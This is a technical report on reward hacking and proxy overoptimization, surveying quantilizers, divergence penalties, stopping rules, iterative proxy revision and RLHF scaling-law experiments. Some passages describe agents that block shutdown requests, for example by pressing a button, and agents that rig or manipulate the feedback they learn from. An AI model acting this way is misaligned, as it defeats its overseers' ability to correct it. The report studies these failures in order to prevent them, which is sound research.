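According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. To illustrate one danger of repetition, suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the base policy takes each step 1% of the time, given the steps before it, so it completes the plan once in 10^20 attempts. If each step scores highest when its turn comes, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 to every step completes the plan every time.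 A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 once, to whole plans, completes it at most once in 10^18 attempts. As with a KL penalty, a limit on each step is much weaker than the same limit on the whole plan.

### When the proxy also underrates actions

The 1/q bound assumes that the proxy misses no benefits, or only limited ones. Carey examines what can be guaranteed without this assumption, given only a limit on the base policy's average hidden loss.

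If hidden harms can be at most c but hidden benefits can be of any size, either maximizing U or copying the base policy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between them. Maximizing U loses at most c, and copying the base policy loses at most its average hidden loss.

If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only an exact copy of the base policy has any guarantee. For example, suppose the base policy takes one action with a hidden harm of a million 0.1% of the time, and another with a hidden benefit of a million equally often, so its average hidden loss is zero. If the harmful action is in the top tenth by proxy score and the beneficial one isn't, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the harmful action 1% of the time and never takes the beneficial one, so it loses 10,000 on average.

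Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base policy:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards how far right it is. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The maximizer leaned forward and fell.
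- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and V subtracts a penalty for time spent with the ball trapped between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball there.

The quantilizers, networks trained to imitate the best-scoring recordings, achieved a higher V than the maximizers in all three tasks. However, a quantilizer did substantially better than a network that imitated all the recordings only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. Among the three tasks, the theory gives a guarantee only for Pinball, and it may not apply to these networks because they only approximate a true quantilizer.

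A similar method helps when an agent's reward signal is wrong in some situations, a setting that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 1% of states show a false reward, and at least 10% of states show a reward of 0.9 or more. If the agent picks at random among those high-reward states, at most a tenth of them are false, so its true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer might settle on a single false state with a true reward of 0. The paper speculates that in a boat race where circling for bonuses scores more than winning, a quantilizing agent could choose among a wide range of winning policies by giving up only about 20% of the observed reward.

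### The chi-squared penalty

A limit on chi-squared divergence is stricter than a limit on KL divergence but looser than a cap on every ratio w of an outcome's new probability to its old one. Chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy.

The earlier base policy gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. If training raises the odd answer's probability to 10%, the chi-squared divergence is 0.82. If that probability had started at 0.01% instead, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100, or about 120 times as large, while the KL divergence would be about four times as large.

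A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/q − 1 = 99. The table shows how common a harmful behaviour can become under three limits, each just loose enough to allow that quantilizer.

| Base probability | Every ratio at most 100 | Chi-squared at most 99 | KL at most 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in ten thousand | 1% | 38% |
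| 1 in a billion | 1 in ten million | 0.03% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in ten billion | 0.001% | 18% |

Under the chi-squared limit, the highest probability a behaviour can reach falls with the square root of its base probability, so sufficiently rare behaviours stay rare. Under the KL limit, this maximum hardly falls as the base probability shrinks.

### A lower bound on true utility

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how a chi-squared penalty can protect V. They observe that designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The paper calls U a correlated proxy if its correlation r with V is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. U may be wrong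 by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs, by the paper's definition, when optimizing U leaves V lower than under the base policy.

Their main theorem concerns any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does:

rise in V ÷ σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [rise in U ÷ σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of V and U under the base policy, χ² is the chi-squared divergence from it, and both rises are measured from the base policy's averages. The proof takes four steps:

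1. Let u and v be U and V after subtracting their base averages and dividing by their standard deviations. Define e = u − r × v, the part of the proxy that V doesn't account for. Under the base policy, e averages zero and has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. The average of e under the new policy equals the base policy's average of w × e. Since e averages zero under the base policy, this is also the base policy's average of (w − 1) × e.
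3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of e is 1 − r² and that of w − 1 is χ², so the average of e under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
4. The average of e under the new policy is also the rise in u minus r times the rise in v. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, so that the square root is 0.44. If the proxy rises by 0.8 standard deviations, V must rise by at least 0.40 of its own standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.4, the bound is slightly negative and doesn't guarantee an improvement. A weaker correlation lowers the largest rise in V that the bound can guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. The proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, so when χ² is 1 the guaranteed rise in V is at most 0.63 standard deviations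 at r = 0.9, and 0.27 at r = 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to derive a training objective, U − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_U × √(1 − r²). The base policy has no divergence from itself, so the theorem's lower bound on its improvement in V is zero. The policy that maximizes the objective also maximizes this bound, so V can't end up below its starting level.

The proof uses only averages of squares, so it requires U and V to have finite variance under the base policy. The corresponding argument for KL divergence uses averages of exponentials, which are infinite when the tail is heavy. For the reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, Kwa and colleagues' construction raises the mean by about 15 points. Raising the construction's threshold from 100 to one million brings its KL divergence close to zero but raises its chi-squared divergence from about 10,000 to about 100 million. Any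 policy that raises this reward's mean by 15 points has a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

The protection from a chi-squared penalty disappears if the reward has infinite variance. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, a policy can raise the mean by 30 points with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01.

Unlike Kwa and colleagues' favourable result for KL penalties, the chi-squared theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of V. But developers need to know the correlation between V and the proxy to set the penalty, and a sample can badly mislead them about it. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy, except that one in a billion outcomes of the base policy lowers V by a million through a harm the proxy ignores. This harm raises the standard deviation of V to about 32 and lowers the true correlation to 0.03.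 A sample of a million outcomes has a 99.9% chance of missing the harm, so developers would probably estimate a correlation of about 0.9 and set too weak a penalty.

The penalty can also rule out real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy is better than the base policy on both U and V, but no policy has a positive bound. In these cases, much of the proxy's variation comes from situations that the policy can't influence, but this variation still counts towards σ_U and so towards the penalty.

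### Penalizing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL term in RLHF compares how the two policies choose their next action, while the penalty in their theorem compares the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less.

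Small changes in actions can add up to large changes in situations. Suppose a system starts in a good situation and can move permanently to a bad one, with a 1% chance at each step under the base policy and 2% under the trained policy. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the share of time in the bad situation rises from 50% to 66%, while the KL divergence between the policies' action choices is only 0.004 nats per step. Laidlaw and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that almost no penalty on action choices, averaged over steps, can guarantee that V doesn't fall. If steps count more evenly and the chances of moving shrink to match, the divergence per step can be made as small as one likes, while the share of time in the bad situation still rises from a half to about two thirds. The divergence summed over the run stays at about 0.13 nats.

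For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five simulated environments. In each, they confirmed that the proxy correlated with V under the base policy and that training on the proxy without a penalty reduced V.

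- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars drive among human drivers. V is minus the total journey time, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway flows faster.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. V is their health, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
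- **RLHF:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for V.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot in a small grid waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes seem watered.

The table gives each method's median V over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. For occupancy penalties, it gives the better of two versions, one that compares only situations and one that compares situations together with actions.

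| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 7.07 |
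| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on V itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In most of the environments, whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. In the glucose and pandemic environments, penalties on occupancy improved on the base policy, while penalties on actions brought almost no gain. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal action by action, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Among the four environments where penalizing occupancy differed from penalizing actions, chi-squared occupancy penalties did better than KL ones in three, and KL did better in the pandemic environment.

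These results show that a good setting exists, but finding it is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method as judged by V, which a developer couldn't measure. They find that occupancy and chi-squared penalties work over a wider range of strengths, so a wrong guess does less harm, but these penalties are harder to apply. Occupancy divergence has no simple formula, so they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' situations and estimated the divergence from its output. Even with the best settings, the pandemic policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on V.

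### When to stop training

Developers who know roughly how wrong the proxy is can also stop training before V starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of policies.

They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The possible policies fill a convex solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so U and V each rise fastest in one fixed direction. The angle between these directions measures how wrong the proxy is. If the angle is zero, U and V rank all policies identically.

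Training that follows the steepest increase in U starts by moving straight in U's direction, so V also rises if the angle between U and V is less than 90°. When training reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises U most, which may lower V. At each new face the path bends further from U's direction, so the risk of lowering V grows as training continues.

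Suppose developers know that the angle between U and V is at most θ. If training is moving at an angle φ to U's direction, its angle to V's direction is at most φ + θ. V can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90°. Since U rises at a rate proportional to the cosine of φ, they get a rule that depends only on U:

stop when the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times its highest possible rate.

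For example, if θ is 30°, training can continue as long as U rises at least half as fast as it could without obstacles. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's pseudocode but correct in its Corollary 1.) Because the gain per unit of distance only falls along the path, the rule also gives the best stopping point for the worst V that the angle allows.

The argument works for any linear U and V on a convex region, so it also applies to the two-attribute example. The directions of U = x and V = x + y are 45° apart. A system that starts at (3, 3) first raises x to 3.58 while y stays at 3. It is then at the edge of the budget, along which U would rise at only 55% of its highest rate. This is less than sin(45°), or 71%, so training stops with V at 6.58. The table shows where training stops if the developers assume a smaller angle.

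| Assumed bound θ | Final x | Final y | Final V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 30° | 3.66 | 2.87 | 6.54 |
| 10° | 4.09 | 1.58 | 5.67 |
| 5° | 4.20 | 0.69 | 4.89 |
| 1° | 4.30 | −1.54 | 2.75 |

If the assumed bound on the angle is 10° or less, V ends below its starting value of 6. Karwowski and colleagues note that if the bound is too small, the result can in the worst case be as bad as training without any stopping rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the method and data used to learn the reward, or from expert judgments of V.

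They tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each one, they made proxies by mixing a random V with an unrelated reward in varying proportions. When they trained on the proxy without stopping early, V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. With the stopping rule and the correct angle, V never fell.

Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, though less when the angle was small. The rule stops as soon as any V within the angle could fall, even though most would keep rising. In about four fifths of cases, V would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that their methods suit situations where avoiding a fall in V is essential.

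The exact calculation is also feasible only in small worlds, because the number of corner points grows exponentially with the number of states. Even the paper's experiments used approximations.

### Goldilocks' law

If too much optimization ruins V and doing none leaves it unchanged, some amount in between might improve it. Marklund and colleagues show that some proxy helps a sufficiently constrained system, however few bits the proxy contains, and they call this Goldilocks' law. The constraint is a KL penalty that keeps the system near the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about V or the environment. At some penalty strength, V ends higher than it would under those policies.

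For the proof, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy that consists of a small fraction of V plus a large amount of independent noise. They show that as optimization begins, average V rises from its starting level at a rate equal to that fraction times the variance of V among the starting policies. For example, if two equally likely policies have V of 0 and 1, and the proxy contains a tenth of V, the variance is 0.25, so average V starts to rise from 0.5 at a rate of 0.025 per unit of optimization power.

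The theorem shows only that some proxy works. A developer's own proxy might be −V, in which case any amount of optimization does harm. The theorem also doesn't identify the right penalty strength or imply that the improvement is large.

When the Boltzmann optimizer's power k rises by a small amount ε, each outcome's probability is multiplied by about 1 + ε × (U − average U). Average V therefore changes by about ε times the covariance of U and V under the current policy. If the covariance is positive under the base policy, increasing k raises average V until the covariance under the current policy reaches zero. This calculation requires the average of e^(kU) to be finite for some positive k, which rules out proxies with a heavy upper tail.

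*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which optimization turns harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives a safe stopping point in advance, but only if you already have a reliable bound on the angle between U and V. The practical disagreement is whether anyone can get such a bound for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences.

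Detecting harm during training may be easier than predicting it beforehand. In the thin-spike example, average V is still near its peak at k = 100 and collapses soon after. A sample of 1,000 states drawn before any optimization has a 67% chance of containing none from the harmful spike. At k = 100, a sample of 1,000 of the system's outcomes would include about ten from it. Someone who can recognize those outcomes as bad can stop there, but not if they raise k from 50 to 300 in a single step and never sample in between.

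## Can people avoid the loss by revising the proxy as they go?

The theorems on omitted attributes cover a proxy that people set once and never revise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study the case where people can constrain the system or replace its proxy while it works. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that V is concave and the cost function is convex. Roughly, further gains in an attribute never add more to V, or use fewer resources, than earlier gains did.

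The recommender meets these conditions. If revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being start at 1, 3, 3 and 9, they use the whole budget and V is 16, while the best attainable V is 20.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

If the system must leave every omitted attribute at its present value, and the proxy U is V with those values filled in, then U and V are equal in every state the system can reach. Any gain in U is therefore an equal gain in V (Proposition 2).

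The size of the gain depends on which attributes the proxy includes. If it includes revenue and engagement quality, the system can only redivide the 10 units of budget that these two already use. It moves both to √5 (about 2.24), and V rises to 16.47. If the proxy includes revenue and well-being, which share 82 units, both end at 6.40 and V rises to 18.81. If it includes only revenue, the system can't improve anything, because no budget is unused.

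The proxy must also weight the included attributes correctly. If one point of engagement quality is worth ten points of revenue in the proxy, the system moves revenue to 0.31 and engagement quality to 3.15, and V falls to 15.46.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Early methods for limiting impact instead restrict changes to the overall state of the world, which can also block changes that people want.

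### Switching the system off

Suppose the system can change attributes the proxy omits, but people can intervene at regular intervals. Each time, they see everything that has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

In the worst case, being able to revise the proxy doesn't help people. The model assumes only that the proxy rises, so before the first check the system might raise revenue from 1 to 1.01 while well-being drops from 9 to 0, which would lower V from 16 to 7.01. People can rule out a loss only by switching the system off immediately, which leaves V where it started (Proposition 3).

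### Proxies that follow sensitivity

To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it must to free resources for an included one.

They then choose the proxy by sensitivity, the gain in V from spending one more small unit of resources on an attribute. The proxy includes the attributes that now have the highest sensitivities and treats the omitted ones as fixed at their current values. Theorem 3 guarantees that, near the starting state, any increase in this proxy also increases V. Resources taken from an omitted attribute go to one where they add more to V, and this holds until the sensitivities have changed too much.

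In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. The starting sensitivities are 0.50 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality and diversity, and 0.06 for well-being, so if the proxy can include only one attribute, it should be revenue. The model doesn't determine which omitted attribute falls as revenue increases. The table assumes the worst case, in which only engagement quality falls.

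| Revenue | Engagement quality | V | Rise in revenue that could wipe out further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 16.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.50 | 2.78 | 16.28 | 1.28 |
| 2.00 | 2.45 | 16.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 16.47 | none needed |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 | already past the peak |

Proposition 4 repeats such steps. At every check, people recalculate the sensitivities and update the proxy. V is certain to rise as long as the system can't leave the safe neighbourhood between two checks. That neighbourhood shrinks as the sensitivities get closer to each other, as the last column shows. A system that raises revenue by 0.4 between checks is safe when revenue is 1 but not when it is 2.2. People therefore have to check more often, or slow the system down, as they approach the limit of what the method can guarantee.

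The limit can be far from the best state. When revenue and engagement quality are both 2.24, they have the same sensitivity, so no single attribute is the most valuable to raise, and the guarantee ends with V at 16.47. If the increase had come from lowering well-being instead, revenue could have reached 3 and V could have reached 17.54 before the guarantee ended.

### Combining the two remedies

People can reach the best state if they keep updating the proxy and the system holds omitted attributes fixed (Proposition 5). Each proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, so resources move from where they do the least good to where they do the most. The results in the table assume that the system finishes optimizing each proxy before the next update and breaks ties arbitrarily.

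| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16.00 |
| Revenue + well-being | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| Engagement quality + revenue | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.40 | 19.40 |
| Diversity + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.00 |

V rises at every step and can't exceed its maximum, so it converges. In the limit all sensitivities must be equal, since otherwise another exchange would raise V. Concavity and convexity then ensure that no other division of the resources gives a higher V.

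### What people have to measure

Neth objects that people who could apply this remedy might not need a proxy. They must be able to measure every attribute, because different attributes enter the proxy at different times. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity in each state, which requires knowing how V responds to it.

The recommender's designers chose a subset proxy because community well-being was hard to measure, yet two of the three proxies in the table include it. If well-being can never enter the proxy and the system holds it at 9, 19 units of budget remain for the other three attributes. The best allocation gives each of them 2.52, so V = 16.55 instead of 20. The designers also couldn't tell that the resources should come from well-being.

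Neth also objects that the result relies on compactness, but this matters less here than it did for the loss theorem. Applying a sigmoid to V multiplies all the sensitivities in a state by the same positive number, so their order stays the same and people would choose the same attributes, though finding that order remains the main difficulty.

People can also use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Neth notes that these proxies can still miss whatever people can't measure.

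### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's weaker proposal, "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether V is rising or falling. They build the best proxy they can and let the system optimize it. If V starts to fall, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and repeat.

This doesn't guarantee the best state or even an improvement, since V may fall from the first step. How much it limits the loss depends on how quickly people notice the decline. In the two-attribute example, V starts at 6 at (3, 3) and peaks at 6.58. If people notice the decline after x has risen by another 0.1, V is 6.52. If they notice after a rise of 0.5, V is 5.68, which is below its starting value.

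A decline in V is hard to notice for the same reason that people needed a proxy. V may depend on things nobody measures, and the damage may appear long after the optimization that caused it. Even a visible decline may have another cause. A natural disaster could lower V while optimizing the proxy is helping, and stopping would then make matters worse. Unrelated improvements could also hide the proxy's harm.

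A warning from the system can also come too late. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a system that knows when its action is harmful and can ask for oversight, but the person responds one round late, so the first harmful action goes ahead. Asking carries a penalty and its benefit comes a round later, so it is worthwhile only if the person is likely enough to respond. The delay divides the required probability by the discount factor, the weight of the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of 20% becomes about 22%.

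### Learning preferences while the system acts

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy continually so that the designer can supply less information in advance. The designer can give feedback on the system's behavior, and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues prove no results about this setting and leave it to future work.

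In their toy problem, a proxy fixed in advance needs 2.3 million bits, most of which concern outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. If the system first finds out which outcomes it can attain and then asks the designer about them one at a time, it finds a safe one after 100 questions on average, since 1% of outcomes are safe. This works only if the designer can recognize an unsafe outcome from a description, before the system brings it about.

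Several recent theorems cover the kind of updating that developers already use, in which reward learning and policy training alternate. In the version that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
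3. They train the policy on the new reward model.

The theorem bounds cumulative regret, the sum over all rounds of how far each round's policy falls short of the best one. After T rounds, this sum is at most proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If it is at most 10√T, for example, the average shortfall per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves a similar bound and finds that collecting k comparisons per round divides the bound by √k. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a handwritten proxy and learns a correction to add to it. One variant also has regret proportional to √T.

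These last two bounds assume that V is a weighted sum of features. The repair method needs the full list of features in advance and learns only their weights. In this report's terms, the theorem covers a tradeoff proxy but not a subset proxy that omits an attribute outside the feature list.

The repair theorem also assumes that people's choices follow V, apart from random mistakes, so that a behaviour whose V is one point higher wins a comparison 73% of the time. If the people comparing behaviours can't see an omitted attribute either, their choices don't follow V, and more comparisons won't reveal what is missing.

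A regret bound also limits the total loss but not the loss in any one round. This matters less when every round starts fresh, as with a new prompt or simulation run. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each round continues from the state reached under the last proxy, and a large early loss may be impossible to undo.

### A guarantee against a reference policy

*Repairing Reward Functions* also contains a theorem that doesn't require V to be a weighted sum. In each round, people compare runs of the policy that is best for the current proxy with runs of a reference policy, such as one already in use. Developers then update the correction. If two successive rounds produce the same optimized policy, its V is at least as high as the reference policy's.

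The theorem assumes that people always prefer the run that falls less short of ideal behaviour, that they compare every possible pair of runs, and that the repaired proxy matches all their choices. Suppose the optimized policy has stopped changing but is worse than the reference policy. People must then have preferred some run of the reference policy to some run of the optimized one. Since the repaired proxy matches that preference, the optimized policy's run must fall short of ideal behaviour as measured by the proxy. This is impossible, because the policy is optimal for that proxy and so none of its runs can fall short.

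The theorem does not guarantee that the policy ever stops changing, and V may be low until it does. According to the paper, it is unclear whether people judge whole runs in this way.

### Updates without new feedback

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the comparisons come from the original model and training moves the policy away from it. Its remedy is to refit the reward model repeatedly, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. A pair of replies that is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the original model counts ten times as much. This needs no new labels, but it can't provide information about behaviour that the original model never showed.

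Revising the proxy with new comparisons can reduce the loss. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds and collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses in each round. A much larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, and refitting the proxy on the comparisons from every round worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design tested.

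In their results, policies that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, while restarting each round from the original model was robust. However, restarting a model from a saved copy does not undo its effects on the world.

### Whether the system lets people change its goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their interactive results depend on the system not hindering people from adjusting the proxy. A capable system pursuing the current proxy has a reason to hinder them, because it will usually score lower on that proxy once it pursues a different one.

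Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to remove this incentive. Suppose an agent has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
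| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If developers forbid refusal, it presses the button. The transformed goal gives each action the value it would have if the agent refused requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent now does best by going directly and accepting. It must also judge each action by this value alone, without planning for later rewards, or it would again have a reason to protect its goal.

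Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update request arrives. The theorem requires that the original goal place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, that an action have the same outside effects whatever goal motivates it, and that blocking an update leave the agent at least slightly worse off. The result describes which goal to give a system but doesn't establish whether training would instil it.

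Corrections can reduce the task's value even if the system accepts them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that if each correction reduces this value by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10. If the correction is a shutdown, the bound applies only when shutting down is nearly the best action.

### Steering the feedback

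A system that learns its goal from people may also influence what they tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker scores 10 by a banker's standards, and being a doctor scores 1 by a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, even if asking her lowered the score by a point under both goals.

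Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to learn, and uninfluenceable if the learned goal depends only on facts about the environment. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process that isn't riggable can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two goals, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will choose the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

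People's preferences can also change in response to the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares how a person's preferences evolve under a policy with how they would have evolved if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes preferences evolve differently than they would have without the system acting. A recommender that updates its proxy from users' ratings could then raise its score by changing what users like, and their ratings would show no decline.

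## Do experiments on trained systems fit the theorems?

Testing the theorems on a trained system requires a measurement of true utility V, which developers lack. Most experiments therefore use a large model's judgments as V, in place of people's.

### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses. Each smaller model was a proxy U. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

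The experiments used two methods to optimize the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats from the base policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and most of these runs had no KL penalty.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

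- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value, and falls back to that value at 25 nats. Reaching the peak takes the best of about 1,400 responses. If β is 0.1 instead, the score peaks at 25 nats, 2.5 standard deviations above its starting value, and reaching the peak would take about 200 billion responses.

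Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization under different methods.

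The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts the gain from refitting the proxy. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is higher by β × d × ln k than with a single round. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so refitting doesn't recover what is lost to ordinary noise in the proxy. Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment is partly consistent with this prediction, since overoptimization shrank over the rounds but did not disappear.

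Taken literally, both formulas imply that V falls without limit as optimization continues, and Gao and colleagues compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. But the best-of-n data stop at about 10 nats, and the formulas must eventually fail because a gold model that scores texts of limited length has a lowest possible score. The gold model is also only a reward model, so if it and the proxies fail to measure the same thing, the experiment won't detect damage there.

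### Larger stand-ins and language-model judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a formula using √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for one using ln M and 57% for a straight line in M.

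They also prove a bound for a simplified model in which gold rewards are normal and independent across responses. The gain in V, in standard deviations, is at most

√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, the most that 600 comparisons can support is a gain of 3.8, and 300,000 comparisons raise this to 5.2. The ceiling stops rising at about 7 nats in the first case and 13 in the second.

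The bound explains why the gains stop, but not why the gold score falls. In the same model, optimizing harder against a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons never lowers the gold score, so the fall must come from how real proxies generalize beyond their data. Aouad and colleagues also chose n by looking at the gold score, which a developer couldn't do, and they did not train a policy.

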